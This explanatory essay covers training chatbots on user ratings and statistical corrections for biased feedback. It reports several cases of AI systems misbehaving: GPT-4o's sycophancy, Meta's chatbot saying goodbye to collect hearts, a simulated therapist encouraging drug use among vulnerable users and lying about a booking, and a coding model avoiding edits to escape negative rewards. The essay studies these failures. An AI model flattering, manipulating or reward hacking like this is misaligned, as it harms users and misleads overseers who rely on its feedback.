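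Adding a new reward can weaken the effect of an existing one, even if the existing one doesn't change. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 0.3 points below a frank one, while the thumbs reward scores it 0.54 points above. A gap of 0.54 is the difference in log-odds between 80% and 70% thumbs up. If the starting model writes both kinds of answer equally often and the penalty weight β is 0.2, training on the main reward alone leaves 18% of answers flattering. Adding the thumbs reward raises this to 46% at half weight and 77% at full weight.

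OpenAI's accounts leave it unclear whether training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was new. The later account describes the ratings as an additional reward signal, but *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, mentions them as a normal part of how the company teaches its models. Earlier versions may therefore have learned from ratings too.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries, whose newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, put more of the blame on ratings. They report that the teams examining the update concluded that training had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. But they also report that the version OpenAI restored, from late March, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot sycophantic. The thumbs reward was added in April, so it can't have caused the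 sycophancy in the March version. Neither of OpenAI's accounts includes a comparison of the update with the same model trained without the thumbs reward, so the reward's share of the blame remains unknown.

### Why the tests didn't stop it

The update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, but none of those required for a release measured sycophancy. It also did well in A/B tests. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that the model was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well to it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

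The A/B test wasn't an independent check, because it measured much the same approval that the model had been trained to win. It may also have ended too early. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) warns that novelty effects can distort evaluations, because people's reactions change as they get used to a model. For example, users may like praise at first but find it annoying after a few days. However, the users who complained about the released version had also volunteered their opinions, so their complaints don't prove that most users had come to dislike it.

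A preference for agreement fits this case best of the biases discussed so far. OpenAI gives the same explanation, and it is consistent with the experiments in which people gave higher ratings to chatbots that took their side. Selection may have added to the problem if pleased users were more likely to leave a rating, but OpenAI has published nothing about who rated the answers.

OpenAI promised to block future releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to its expert testers, and sometimes let interested users try a model early. Early trials may catch obvious problems, but like user ratings, they rely on volunteers.

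OpenAI also planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback. In August 2025, it wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it had "changed how we use feedback", but didn't explain how. It was working on better measures of long-term usefulness and still tracked whether users returned daily, weekly or monthly. Return rates alone would not have revealed the April problem, since the sycophantic version had raised them.

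### Training on hearts

Meta's experiment isolates the effect of ratings much better. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight of the heart reward, which came from the classifier trained on users' hearts. All three also had a helpfulness reward weighted 0.7 and a safety reward weighted 0.3, both based on annotators' comparisons. During training, each version wrote four answers to a prompt and learned from the one that scored highest.

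The researchers then randomly assigned Meta AI users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

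Han and colleagues describe the drop in helpfulness as 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one. These percentages are hard to interpret because adding a constant to every score would change them without changing a Bradley–Terry model's predictions. If the differences in the table applied equally to every prompt, the helpfulness model would predict that people prefer the original version's answer to the lower-weight version's 52% of the time, and to the higher-weight version's 56% of the time.

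The heart reward also penalised some valid refusals, which rarely get hearts. The researchers tried to filter such examples out of the training data with a safety classifier, but this helped only slightly, so they relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. The safety violations show that it didn't fully do so.

### Saying goodbye for a heart

The version with the strongest heart reward began to end conversations for no reason. When a user typed gibberish, it said goodbye, and it did so again when the user typed more. The chatbot had learned to say goodbye from the hearts that users left as they finished conversations. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward score through features that don't make its answers better.

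Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one example, a user said their day was going badly. The original version ended its reply with "What's on your mind?", while the reply with the higher heart score ended with a list of places to find support.

However, farewells explain little of the 28% increase in hearts. If messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, as in the training data, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would have increased hearts by only about 2%. The chatbot's tone probably mattered more. Its answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, though their length hardly changed. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

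Shorter conversations could also have raised the rate, because Han and colleagues counted hearts per prompt. Suppose users leave one heart per hundred conversations, whatever the chatbot does. If the average conversation shrinks from five prompts to four because the chatbot stops asking questions, hearts per prompt rise by 25%. The published rates can't rule this out. *When Both Sides Adapt* describes a related problem, in which a model improves its results by steering users towards easier requests, for example by offering simple follow-up tasks.

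The reward model predicted the actual increase in hearts fairly well. Its average score rose by 18% for the lower-weight version and 33% for the higher-weight one, both within the margins of error of the live results. Han and colleagues suggest building stronger reward models, which might stop the chatbot from saying goodbye in reply to gibberish. But if users do leave more hearts on cheerful farewells, a more accurate prediction of hearts will still favour them.

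The farewells look like a result of selection, because users chose when to click and the reward model treated the absence of a click as a negative. Users may have liked the warmth of the cheerful tone, or the tone may have improved their mood and made them rate more generously. These explanations are inferences, since nobody asked the users why they clicked.

### The case for hearts

Han and colleagues still consider hearts a useful signal. The correlation of 0.95 between predicted and actual hearts came from chatbot versions that Meta had not trained on hearts directly, so it shows that the reward model could predict reactions to ordinary changes. Thumbs up were also linked to retention, though less strongly than hearts. A thumbs-up rate ten percentage points higher was associated with 5% higher odds of staying.

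They also tested whether a reward model can learn to rank answers from single ratings. They took a public dataset of comparisons, kept one answer from each pair and labelled it good or bad depending on whether the annotator had preferred it. A reward model trained on these labels was only 3% less accurate at predicting preferences than one trained on the full comparisons. This answers the objection that users giving thumbs ratings see only one answer at a time, but not the objection that users choose which answers to rate, because every answer in this experiment had a label.

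The researchers recommend using predicted hearts to help decide which version to release, but only alongside checks for helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. Their reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and they warn that, used alone, it would mostly measure positive tone.

### What another Meta team found

Nie and colleagues, who built the chatbots for Meta's AI characters, found four problems with training directly on user reactions. They give no figures for the size of each problem. The last column of the table is an inference.

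| Problem | What users did | What the reward model learned | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed feedback | Ignored clarifying questions and rated the final answer | To prefer long answers to clarifying questions | Selection |
| Ending bias | Pressed thumbs-up at the end, when flattery is common | To prefer flattering farewells | Selection, perhaps also a liking for flattery |
| Uneven ratios | Gave more positive reactions in some uses than others | To recognise the use and ignore the answer's quality | Selection, or real differences in satisfaction |
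| Confounding context | Reacted to how the whole conversation had gone | To rely on the sentiment of earlier messages | Mood, or satisfaction with earlier answers |

Delayed feedback is especially harmful because it changes the ranking of answers to the same prompt. When a request is vague, a chatbot can ask what the user means or guess, and the reward model scores guessing higher. This could also explain why the versions trained on hearts asked fewer questions. Uneven ratios between uses distort these rankings less, because all the candidate answers to a prompt belong to the same use.

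Nie and colleagues compare the ending bias to the sycophancy in ChatGPT, but the two problems may need different solutions. A user who gives a thumbs-up to say thanks at the end of a conversation isn't necessarily rewarding the chatbot for agreeing with them.

A different signal can make a model ask too many questions. Cursor's *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026) describes training a coding assistant on how programmers respond to its work, such as whether they keep its edits. In an A/B test, Cursor found that edits survived 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. But according to a summary by daily.dev, the model also learned to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions, and to issue broken commands to avoid negative rewards. Selection seems the closest match here too, although the model was influencing which of its actions were judged, since programmers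 can't reject an edit it never makes.

### The failure of version 12

Between July 2024 and April 2025, Nie and colleagues released a series of chatbots, most of which did better than their predecessors in week-long A/B tests. Version 12, from November 2024, was the clearest failure. It barely changed how regularly people used the characters, and it reduced active users' engagement with them by 2.9%, with a margin of error of 2.7 percentage points.

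The researchers blamed excessive training against their preference model, which had learned from paid annotators' comparisons. They had measured how often this kind of model preferred each new version's answers to those of the previous version:

| | Version 11 | Version 12 | Version 13 | Version 14 | Version 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New version preferred, users' prompts | 66.5% | 70.7% | 58.8% | 68.1% | 55.7% |
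| New version preferred, internal prompts | 63.7% | 43.7% | 57.3% | 57.3% | 50.3% |
| Change in regular use | +4.5% | +0.05% | +2.1% | +8.8% | +0.4% |
| Change in amount of use | +18.2% | −2.9% | +19.4% | +11.2% | +5.0% |

Nie and colleagues concluded that the preference rate should stay below 65%, and wrote that later versions stayed below it. But they report a rate of 68.1% for version 14, one of the most successful versions. A disagreement between results on users' prompts and internal prompts looks like a better warning, because only version 12 did very well on one and badly on the other.

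The researchers cite version 12 as a reason for keeping user-signal reward models out of reinforcement learning, but they don't say that such a model helped train it. This makes it an unclear example of failure caused by user ratings. It does show that a reward based on paid annotators can fail in a similar way if a model is optimized too strongly for it. The user-signal models might not have prevented the failure, since scores from the models predicting thumbs up and continued conversation generally rose from version 7 to version 12.

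Meta's team kept those two models only for ranking candidate answers, which limits their influence to helping choose among answers that an existing model has already written. This doesn't remove the biases, since a ranking can still favour a guess over a clarifying question.

The team also found that a chatbot can develop bad habits that the reward doesn't encourage. They removed all emojis from answers before the reward model scored them, yet the average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the chatbot imitating earlier messages in the conversation. A change in style after training on ratings is therefore weak evidence that users rewarded that style, unless the study includes a comparison like Han and colleagues'.

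### When only a few users reward harm

The GPT-4o update flattered so many people that users noticed quickly. Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already studied a less visible danger in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, a small model even then, using KTO, which learns from single ratings. Other language models played the users and supplied the feedback.

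In one setting, users talked to a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drug use. Only 2% of them gave positive feedback when the chatbot encouraged the harmful behaviour. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. It did so even when the descriptions didn't mention that the users were gullible.

Average ratings would hardly reveal such behaviour. If harmful encouragement raised the thumbs-up rate among the vulnerable 2% of users from 40% to 90%, the overall rate would rise by one percentage point, and a developer would probably welcome the increase. Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language didn't reveal the behaviour either. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no worse on them than the original.

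Williams and colleagues had limited success in preventing the problem. Even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data, harmful behaviour fell only a little, although scores on the benchmarks improved. They also used another model to remove harmful conversations before training. In a setting where a booking tool had failed, the chatbot then stopped lying that it had made the booking and tried to talk users out of travelling instead.

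The simulation can't show how common such users are, because the researchers decided in advance which users would reward harm. It does show that a model can learn from a small group of users without treating everyone the same way. A model has less opportunity to do this with paid annotators, since it usually knows nothing about them. A user's messages, however, can reveal what the user wants to hear and how easily they can be persuaded.

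The therapy example reflects a preference for agreement, but only because the researchers gave the simulated users that preference. The false booking is a different kind of measurement error. Users were pleased because they believed the chatbot had made the booking, and when they rated it they had no way of knowing that it hadn't.

### Ratings that taught almost nothing

In these cases, the model learned something from the ratings, even if it was the wrong thing, but an early attempt at eBay found almost no usable signal in them. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) used about 148,000 star ratings that shoppers had given to Spanish translations of 69,412 product titles. Half of the titles had five stars.

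Three bilingual experts re-rated 1,000 of the translations, and their average ratings had almost no correlation with the shoppers' (−0.05). The experts also agreed poorly with one another, which probably explains part of the mismatch. In a simpler test, three other annotators said whether they agreed with individual shopper ratings. The majority agreed with only 42% of the ratings, mostly the high ones.

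One rejected rating was a single star for the translated title of a packet of bean seeds. Experts had given the same title almost five stars, but the translation had split up "Purple King", the name of a bean variety. A gardener looking for that variety might reasonably have objected, so expert ratings aren't a perfect standard either.

Training a translation system on users' star ratings did not improve it. Kreutzer and colleagues measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation by its overlap with a reference translation. The original system scored 28.4, while systems trained directly on the real ratings and on randomly shuffled ratings both scored 28.2. Another method raised the predicted star rating but not the BLEU score, because its reward model overrated translations with serious mistakes.

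Training on only the five-star translations raised the score to 34.4, about the same as training on a random selection of the same size (34.2) or on all the translations (34.5). The differences between these three results were not statistically significant. The system had benefited from seeing translated product titles, whatever their rating.

Kreutzer and colleagues suspect that shoppers were partly rating the picture, the product or their experience of buying it. If so, feelings about something else affected the ratings, as mood can. They couldn't test this explanation. Shoppers also weren't told what each number of stars meant.

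Shoppers' searches were more useful. When someone searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, the researchers rewarded the system for using the words the shopper had typed. After this training, titles contained 68% of the search words by their measure, compared with 63% after ordinary training on the same translations. The clearest gain was therefore in the use of search words, which the researchers had rewarded, while the BLEU score hardly changed (34.5 compared with 34.4).

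## When does reweighting the ratings work?

Suppose 70% of a chatbot's answers are about coding and 30% are for companionship. Users are satisfied with 90% of the coding answers and 60% of the companionship answers. They rate 0.5% of the coding answers and 3% of the companionship answers. Everyone rates honestly, and within each topic satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to rate, so the ratings are missing at random once the topic is known. For every 100,000 answers, the developer sees the following:

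| | Coding | Companionship | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 70,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| Rated answers | 350 | 900 | 1,250 |
| Thumbs up | 315 | 540 | 855 |
| Thumbs up among rated answers | 90% | 60% | 68% |

The raw share is 13 points below the true satisfaction rate of 81%, because companionship accounts for 72% of the ratings but only 30% of the answers. The developer can correct this by weighting each topic's satisfaction rate by its share of the answers: 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 60% = 81%.

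Survey statisticians call this post-stratification. They divide the population into cells, or strata, estimate the average in each cell from the people who responded, and combine the cells according to their true sizes:

Σⱼ Nⱼȳⱼ / Σⱼ Nⱼ.

Here Nⱼ is the number of answers in cell j, rated or not, and ȳⱼ is the share of thumbs up among the rated ones. Pollsters usually have to take the cell sizes from a census or another survey, but a chatbot company can count its own answers. The method gives the right result if the ratings are missing at random within each cell.

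### From cells to weights

The same correction can be made by weighting each rating. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) divides each group's share of the population by its share of the sample to get the weight. In the example, a coding rating gets a weight of 0.70/0.28 = 2.5 and a companionship rating gets 0.30/0.72 = 0.42, so each coding rating counts six times as much as a companionship rating.

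Inverse propensity weighting reaches the same ratio from the other direction. If users rate 0.5% of coding answers, each rating stands for 200 answers, and each companionship rating stands for 33. In general, the estimate is

(1/N) Σ Fᵢ / e(xᵢ),

where the sum runs over rated answers, N counts all answers, and e(x) is the rating propensity for answers with observed features x. If ratings are missing at random, the share of answers with features x that are both rated and satisfactory is e(x) × P(Y = 1 | x). Dividing by e(x) leaves the satisfaction rate. The features don't have to form cells, because a developer can estimate e(x) with a logistic regression on dozens of them. But every kind of answer needs some chance of a rating, since no weight can make up for a group that never rates.

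This formula is noisy even when the propensities are correct. In the example, its 95% margin of error is about 7 points, because the number of coding ratings varies by chance and each one adds 200 answers to the total. Dividing by the sum of the weights, Σ 1/e(xᵢ), instead of N cuts the margin to about 2.5 points but adds a small bias. Using the fraction of answers that users actually rated in each topic as the propensities turns the formula into post-stratification, with a margin of 2.4 points. Estimated propensities can therefore work better than the true ones. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) reports the same result in a simulation with film ratings.

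Cells multiply quickly. Ten topics, twenty languages, five bands of account age and four positions in the conversation make 4,000 cells, many of them without a single rating. Raking avoids this by matching the totals for each feature separately. The analyst multiplies the weights of all ratings on topic k by

Tₖ / Σ wᵢ,

where Tₖ is the number of answers on that topic and the sum covers the current weights of its ratings. The weighted ratings now match the traffic by topic. The analyst then does the same for language, which disturbs the topics a little, and goes round again until everything matches. Raking removes the bias if the influences on rating multiply. For example, if companionship users rate six times as often as coders, and new users four times as often as old ones, then new companionship users should rate 24 times as often as old coders. If they rate 100 times as often, matching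 the separate totals won't fully correct for them.

### The Xbox polls

Another way to handle thin cells is to let them learn from one another. Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP) first predicts the average in every cell with a model such as

P(Y = 1) = σ(α + a_topic + a_language + a_age),

where each set of effects comes from a bell curve centred on zero, whose width the model estimates from the data. A topic with thousands of ratings gets an effect close to its own average, and the model pulls one with three ratings towards the other topics. The analyst then combines the predictions by cell size, as in ordinary post-stratification.

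The best-known demonstration of reweighting used a poll on Microsoft's Xbox games console. *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015) analysed 750,148 interviews with 345,858 people who had chosen to take part before the 2012 US presidential election. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of the electorate, and people under 30 made up 65% of the sample but 19% of the electorate. Mitt Romney lost the election, but the raw answers had pointed to a landslide in his favour.

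The researchers divided voters by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote, which gave 176,256 cells, or about two respondents per cell. They took the cell sizes from 2008 exit polls. On the day before the election, the adjusted estimate of Barack Obama's support was 0.6 percentage points from the result. Across the 50 states and Washington, DC, the average error was 2.5 points.

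The analysis covered only one election and was published afterward, though the researchers avoided using 2012 exit polls so that a forecaster could have done the same in advance. The choice of cells probably mattered as much as the model. A respondent's party and previous vote strongly predict their next vote, so people within a cell mostly agreed and it mattered less which of them responded.

Adjusting the Xbox data for sex and age alone would have left a large bias in the trend. Gelman, Goel and colleagues found in *The Mythical Swing Voter* that campaign events changed who answered the polls more than they changed how people intended to vote. When Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) also adjusted for party, they found that much of the apparent movement came from Democrats and Republicans responding at different rates. A controversial update could likewise shift a chatbot's thumbs-up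 share by changing who rates it.

### Two models, one of which may be wrong

MRP relies on a model of satisfaction and inverse propensity weighting on a model of who rates. The doubly robust estimator uses both:

(1/N) Σ [q(xᵢ) + Rᵢ(Fᵢ − q(xᵢ)) / e(xᵢ)].

The sum now runs over all answers. The first term, q(x), is the predicted chance that the user was satisfied. The second term applies only to rated answers. It weights each prediction's error by the inverse propensity, so that the weighted errors estimate the prediction error across all answers.

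If the predictions are right, their errors average zero however the analyst weights them. If the propensities are right, the second term removes whatever bias the predictions have. The two-topic example shows both cases. The wrong predictions below put satisfaction at 80% for both topics, and the wrong propensities put the rating rate for both at 1.25%, the overall rate.

| | Right propensities | Wrong propensities |
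|---|---|---|
| Right predictions | 81% | 81% |
| Wrong predictions | 81% | 68% |

When both models are wrong, the estimate in this example equals the raw share. *Optimal Policy Learning for Multi-Action Treatment with Risk Preference using Stata* (2025) also warns that errors in the two models can compound and that propensities near zero still make the result unstable.

The predictions could come from a language model that judges every answer. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes this for expert reviews. A language model scores everything, people score a subsample, and the doubly robust formula combines the two sets of scores. Since the researchers choose the subsample, they know the propensities exactly, so the estimate stays right even if the model's scores are poor.

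A developer with volunteers' ratings has no such guarantee, because the propensities are also estimates. If q(x) comes from the thumbs data, both models are likely to be wrong at the same time, because both assume that the ratings are missing at random.

### Choosing the strata

Useful strata predict both whether users leave a rating and whether they are satisfied. Weighting on a feature that predicts only whether users leave a rating makes the weights more uneven without removing any bias. If a feature predicts only satisfaction, there is little bias for it to remove, although it can make the estimate more precise.

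Topic is the obvious variable to weight by. Morandi and Viswanathan used software to group prompts by meaning. When only the topic affected who rated, weighting reduced the error from 2.5 points to 0.2, but it failed when dissatisfied users rated more readily than satisfied ones on the same topic. The software also couldn't assign 49% of the prompts to any topic, and the researchers excluded those prompts. A developer who did the same would have a corrected figure for about half of the traffic.

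The logs usually offer three more features:

- **Language.** People who write in different languages may differ in how readily they rate, and the chatbot may serve some of them worse.
- **Account age.** New users may try out the buttons, while the older accounts belong to people who liked the chatbot enough to stay.
- **Place in the conversation.** Since Meta's users often left a heart as they said goodbye, a developer should give the few ratings in mid-conversation more weight.

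Privacy rules may make some of this information unavailable. For example, once Anthropic has removed a business customer's identity from the feedback, an analyst can't look up the account's age. The records may also lack users' age and gender, which pollsters rely on, and Eckman and colleagues note that collecting such details about annotators raises privacy concerns. However, post-stratification needs only the cell that each rating belongs to and the number of answers in each cell. A company could attach a broad label such as "coding, English, account under a month old" to the rating and then delete the identity. It would still need permission to sort the unrated conversations by topic so that it could count the answers in each cell.

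Other features are missing from the log whatever the logging rules are. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) points out that users' objectives can't be observed directly. For example, one person may ask for an essay to learn from it, while another may plan to hand it in.

### How much of the error goes away?

Schnabel and colleagues' results show how much the success of reweighting depends on knowing why people rate. They trained recommender systems, with and without propensity weights, to predict what each user would think of each product. They then tested the predictions on products they had picked at random.

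In one test, 290 paid online workers shopped for a coat in a simulated store. Each rated 24 coats they had looked at while shopping and 16 chosen at random. Schnabel and colleagues estimated the propensities from observed features, such as the worker's age group and interest in fashion, and the coat's type and colour. Weighting reduced the mean squared error by 9%, from 1.202 to 1.093.

On the Yahoo music ratings, the error fell from 1.891 to 0.989, or by 48%. But there the researchers let the propensity depend on the rating itself, using

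P(rated | r stars) = P(r stars | rated) × P(rated) / P(r stars).

The log supplies every term on the right-hand side except the denominator, the share of songs that would get r stars if people rated all of them. The researchers estimated that share from 5% of the random ratings, or about 2,700 ratings, so the larger improvement can't be credited to features in the log. A developer who has only thumbs data and a list of topics is in a situation closer to the coat experiment, though the two datasets differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gap to the propensities.

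Reweighting can also leave most of a bias in place. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) examines tests that check whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, but only on problems the model solved. This selection made the faithfulness rate about 7 points too high. Weighting by the number of steps in a problem removed 23% of the gap with one propensity model and 34% with another. The number of steps evidently explained only part of the difference between solved and unsolved problems.

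### Weights in the reward model's loss

To train a reward model on weighted ratings, the developer multiplies each rating's penalty by its weight:

−(1/N) Σ [Fᵢ log σ(uᵢ) + (1 − Fᵢ) log(1 − σ(uᵢ))] / e(xᵢ).

Reweighting gives each coding rating in the two-topic example six times as much weight in training the reward model as a companionship rating. If the propensities are right, the weighted average penalty over the rated answers estimates what the average would have been if users had rated every answer.

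These weights may help less in training a reward model than in estimating an average rating. The reward model takes the conversation as input, so it can distinguish coding from companionship. Of the rated coding answers, 90% have a thumbs up, and a flexible model with enough data will learn that rate with or without weights. The weights mainly help a model that can't fit all the ratings well. Without them, companionship would make up 72% of its training, and it might make more mistakes about code.

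Reweighting matters more when people's willingness to rate depends on something missing from the reward model's input. For example, new and experienced users might send equal numbers of prompts, but new users rate 4% of answers and experienced users rate 1%, and the text of the conversation doesn't reveal which group a user belongs to.

| | Long explanation | Short answer |
|---|---|---|
| New users satisfied | 90% | 65% |
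| Experienced users satisfied | 50% | 85% |
| All users satisfied | 70% | 75% |
| Thumbs up, unweighted | 82% | 69% |
| Thumbs up, weighted by account age | 70% | 75% |

Training on unweighted ratings would teach the chatbot to write long explanations for everyone. Weighting by account age restores the right order, even though account age is not an input to the reward model.

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) found the same contrast in simulations of a medical problem in which doctors learn diagnoses only for the patients they test. Weights based on the inputs the model already used changed nothing, but adding a hidden influence on testing to the weights raised the model's score for telling sick patients from healthy ones to 0.638, where 0.5 is chance.

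Weighting can also make a model's predicted probabilities more accurate without improving its decisions. Eckman and colleagues simulated a pool of tweet annotators that under-represented people who are quicker to take offence, then copied those people's labels until the groups were in proportion. The predicted probabilities of offensive language moved closer to the true shares, but yes-or-no classification accuracy hardly changed. For hate speech, which was rare in the data, copying helped only on ambiguous tweets.

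Wang, Yang and colleagues tested several of these corrections in their simulation of users who react to only some of the answers they like. The table gives the share of the variation in true preferences that each reward model explained.

| | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12% | 15% | 55% |
| Inverse propensity weights | 6% | 15% | 59% |
| Doubly robust | 10% | 23% | 50% |
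| Stabilised doubly robust | 18% | 36% | 69% |

Simple weighting did worse than no correction on one dataset and made almost no difference on another. The test was harsh because the methods had to treat every missing reaction as a negative, and because users' true preferences influenced whether they reacted, which breaks the assumption behind the weights. Real thumbs data are likely to break that assumption too.

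Two methods have more encouraging results but address a different problem. As a chatbot changes during training, its answers become less like those the reward model learned from. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) retrains the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to pairs of answers that the current chatbot would be more likely to write. It reports better chatbots on a summarisation task and a conversation task without new ratings. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trains the chatbot with a doubly robust formula, which needs a correct model of either people's preferences or how the original answers were generated, but not both.

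In both methods, the propensity is the chance that a chatbot writes a given answer. A developer who has the chatbot can calculate that chance, but the chance that a user rates the answer always has to be estimated. The papers therefore show that weights can work in preference training, but they don't test the harder step of finding the right weights for volunteers' ratings.

### The price of rare ratings

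Rating propensities below 1% are a problem only when they make the weights uneven. If users rated 0.6% of answers on every topic, every weight would be about 167 and the weights would cancel out. But weights can vary more when propensities are low. If propensities range from 50% to 100%, the largest weight is at most twice the smallest, whereas a topic rated 0.02% of the time gets 150 times the weight of one rated 3% of the time.

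Suppose medical questions make up 5% of the traffic, and users are satisfied with 40% of the medical answers but rate only 0.02% of them. Coding and companionship share the rest of the traffic in the same proportions as before. True satisfaction is now 79%. In 100,000 answers there will be about one medical rating, with a weight of 5,000. Changing that rating from thumbs-down to thumbs-up raises the estimate for the whole chatbot by five percentage points.

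Pollsters' usual version of the effective sample size measures the damage:

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

It is about 630 for the coding and companionship ratings and falls to about 250 when the medical rating is added. The same problem affects reward models. In Ackermann and colleagues' analysis, the upper bound on the reward model's error grows in proportion to the largest weight.

The usual compromise is trimming, which caps the weights. With a cap of 500, the medical rating can move the estimate by only half a point. But medical answers then have about a tenth of their proper influence, so the estimate averages 81% instead of 79%. This trade is reasonable with 100,000 answers. With ten million, there would be about 100 medical ratings and little noise to remove, but the trimmed estimate would still be about two points too high, so the cap should rise as ratings accumulate.

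Schnabel and colleagues' error bound also implies that overestimating small propensities can help if it reduces noise by more than it adds in bias. Ackermann and colleagues mention a gentler option, raising every weight to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, the ratio of 150 between the medical and companionship weights shrinks to about 12. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) compares chatbots using both human votes and an automated judge, and adjusts how much it relies on the judge for each pair of chatbots, partly to limit noise where people have seldom voted.

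None of these remedies makes the propensities more accurate. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) describes setting propensities as a major challenge even after years of research on recommender systems. Small propensities are especially sensitive to error, because mistaking 0.02% for 0.04% halves the weight.

### Flattery and mood after weighting

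Accurate weights correct only for who is counted, not for inflated ratings. Suppose the chatbot starts flattering its companionship users, and this raises their thumbs-up share from 60% to 70% without doing them any good. The raw share for the two-topic chatbot rises by about 7 points and the weighted share by 3. Weighting reduces the effect here only because companionship users were over-represented among the ratings. If flattery instead raised the thumbs-up share among coding users by 5 points, the raw share would rise by 1.4 points and the weighted share by 3.5.

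In either topic, reweighting also leaves the flattering answer's advantage over a frank one unchanged, because ratings in the same cell get the same weight. A developer who can recognise frustrated users could weight those users' ratings to match their share of the traffic, but still wouldn't know how they would have rated the same answers in a better mood.

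## What can be done when satisfaction itself decides who rates?

Weighting by topic doesn't help if, within a topic, dissatisfied users rate more readily than satisfied ones. Consider again the chatbot that gave 100,000 answers and received 800 thumbs up and 1,000 thumbs down, all of them honest. The developer wants to know p, the share of satisfied users. But the counts also depend on how often satisfied users rate (e₁) and how often dissatisfied users do (e₀):

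p × e₁ = 0.8% and (1 − p) × e₀ = 1.0%.

These are two equations with three unknowns, so many combinations fit:

| Satisfied users | Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate | Thumbs up | Thumbs down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 1.25% | 800 | 1,000 |
| 44% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 800 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1% | 5% | 800 | 1,000 |

When satisfaction affects who rates, a chatbot that fails most of its users can produce the same ratings log as one that pleases most of them. Splitting the answers into 18 topics doesn't solve this. Each topic provides two numbers, the shares of answers rated up and rated down, but has three unknowns: the share of users who were satisfied, the rate at which satisfied users leave ratings, and the rate at which dissatisfied users do. The 18 topics therefore give 36 numbers for 54 unknowns.

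Medical surveys have the same problem. People who suspect they have HIV may decline a test for fear of stigma, as *Correcting for selection bias in HIV prevalence estimates* explains.

### The worst-case range

The developer can still work out which values of p are possible. If every user who didn't rate was dissatisfied, only 0.8% of users were satisfied. If every one of them was satisfied, 99% were. In general,

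P(Y = 1, R = 1) ≤ P(Y = 1) ≤ P(Y = 1, R = 1) + P(R = 0).

The width of this range is the share of answers left unrated, here 98.2 percentage points. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, reviews the use of such bounds in economics, a practice he helped establish. He distinguishes statistical imprecision, which shrinks as a sample grows, from identification problems, which don't. A larger sample contains more ratings but also proportionally more missing ones, so the range stays equally wide.

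Survey statisticians considered a similar worst-case approach in the 1950s. One of them, William Cochran, later decided that the possible errors it gave were too large to be useful. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) makes the related complaint that worst-case bounds on a treatment's effect often include zero. For an A/B test with so few ratings, the bounds would always include zero, so the developer couldn't tell which version satisfied more users.

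Manski replies that a wide range is an honest result. He considers the assumption that data are missing at random rarely credible outside an ideal experiment, and suspects that researchers often adopt it because it gives them a single number. His "Law of Decreasing Credibility" holds that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends adding assumptions step by step and reporting how much each one narrows the range. For the example, that might look like this:

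| Assumption | Possible share of satisfied users |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8% to 99% |
| Neither group rates more than 10% of answers | 8% to 90% |
| In addition, dissatisfied users rate at least as readily as satisfied ones | 44% to 90% |
| In addition, they rate at most five times as readily | 44% to 80% |
| Both groups rate equally readily | 44% |

Nearly all the narrowing comes from assumptions about users, and very little from the 1,800 ratings.

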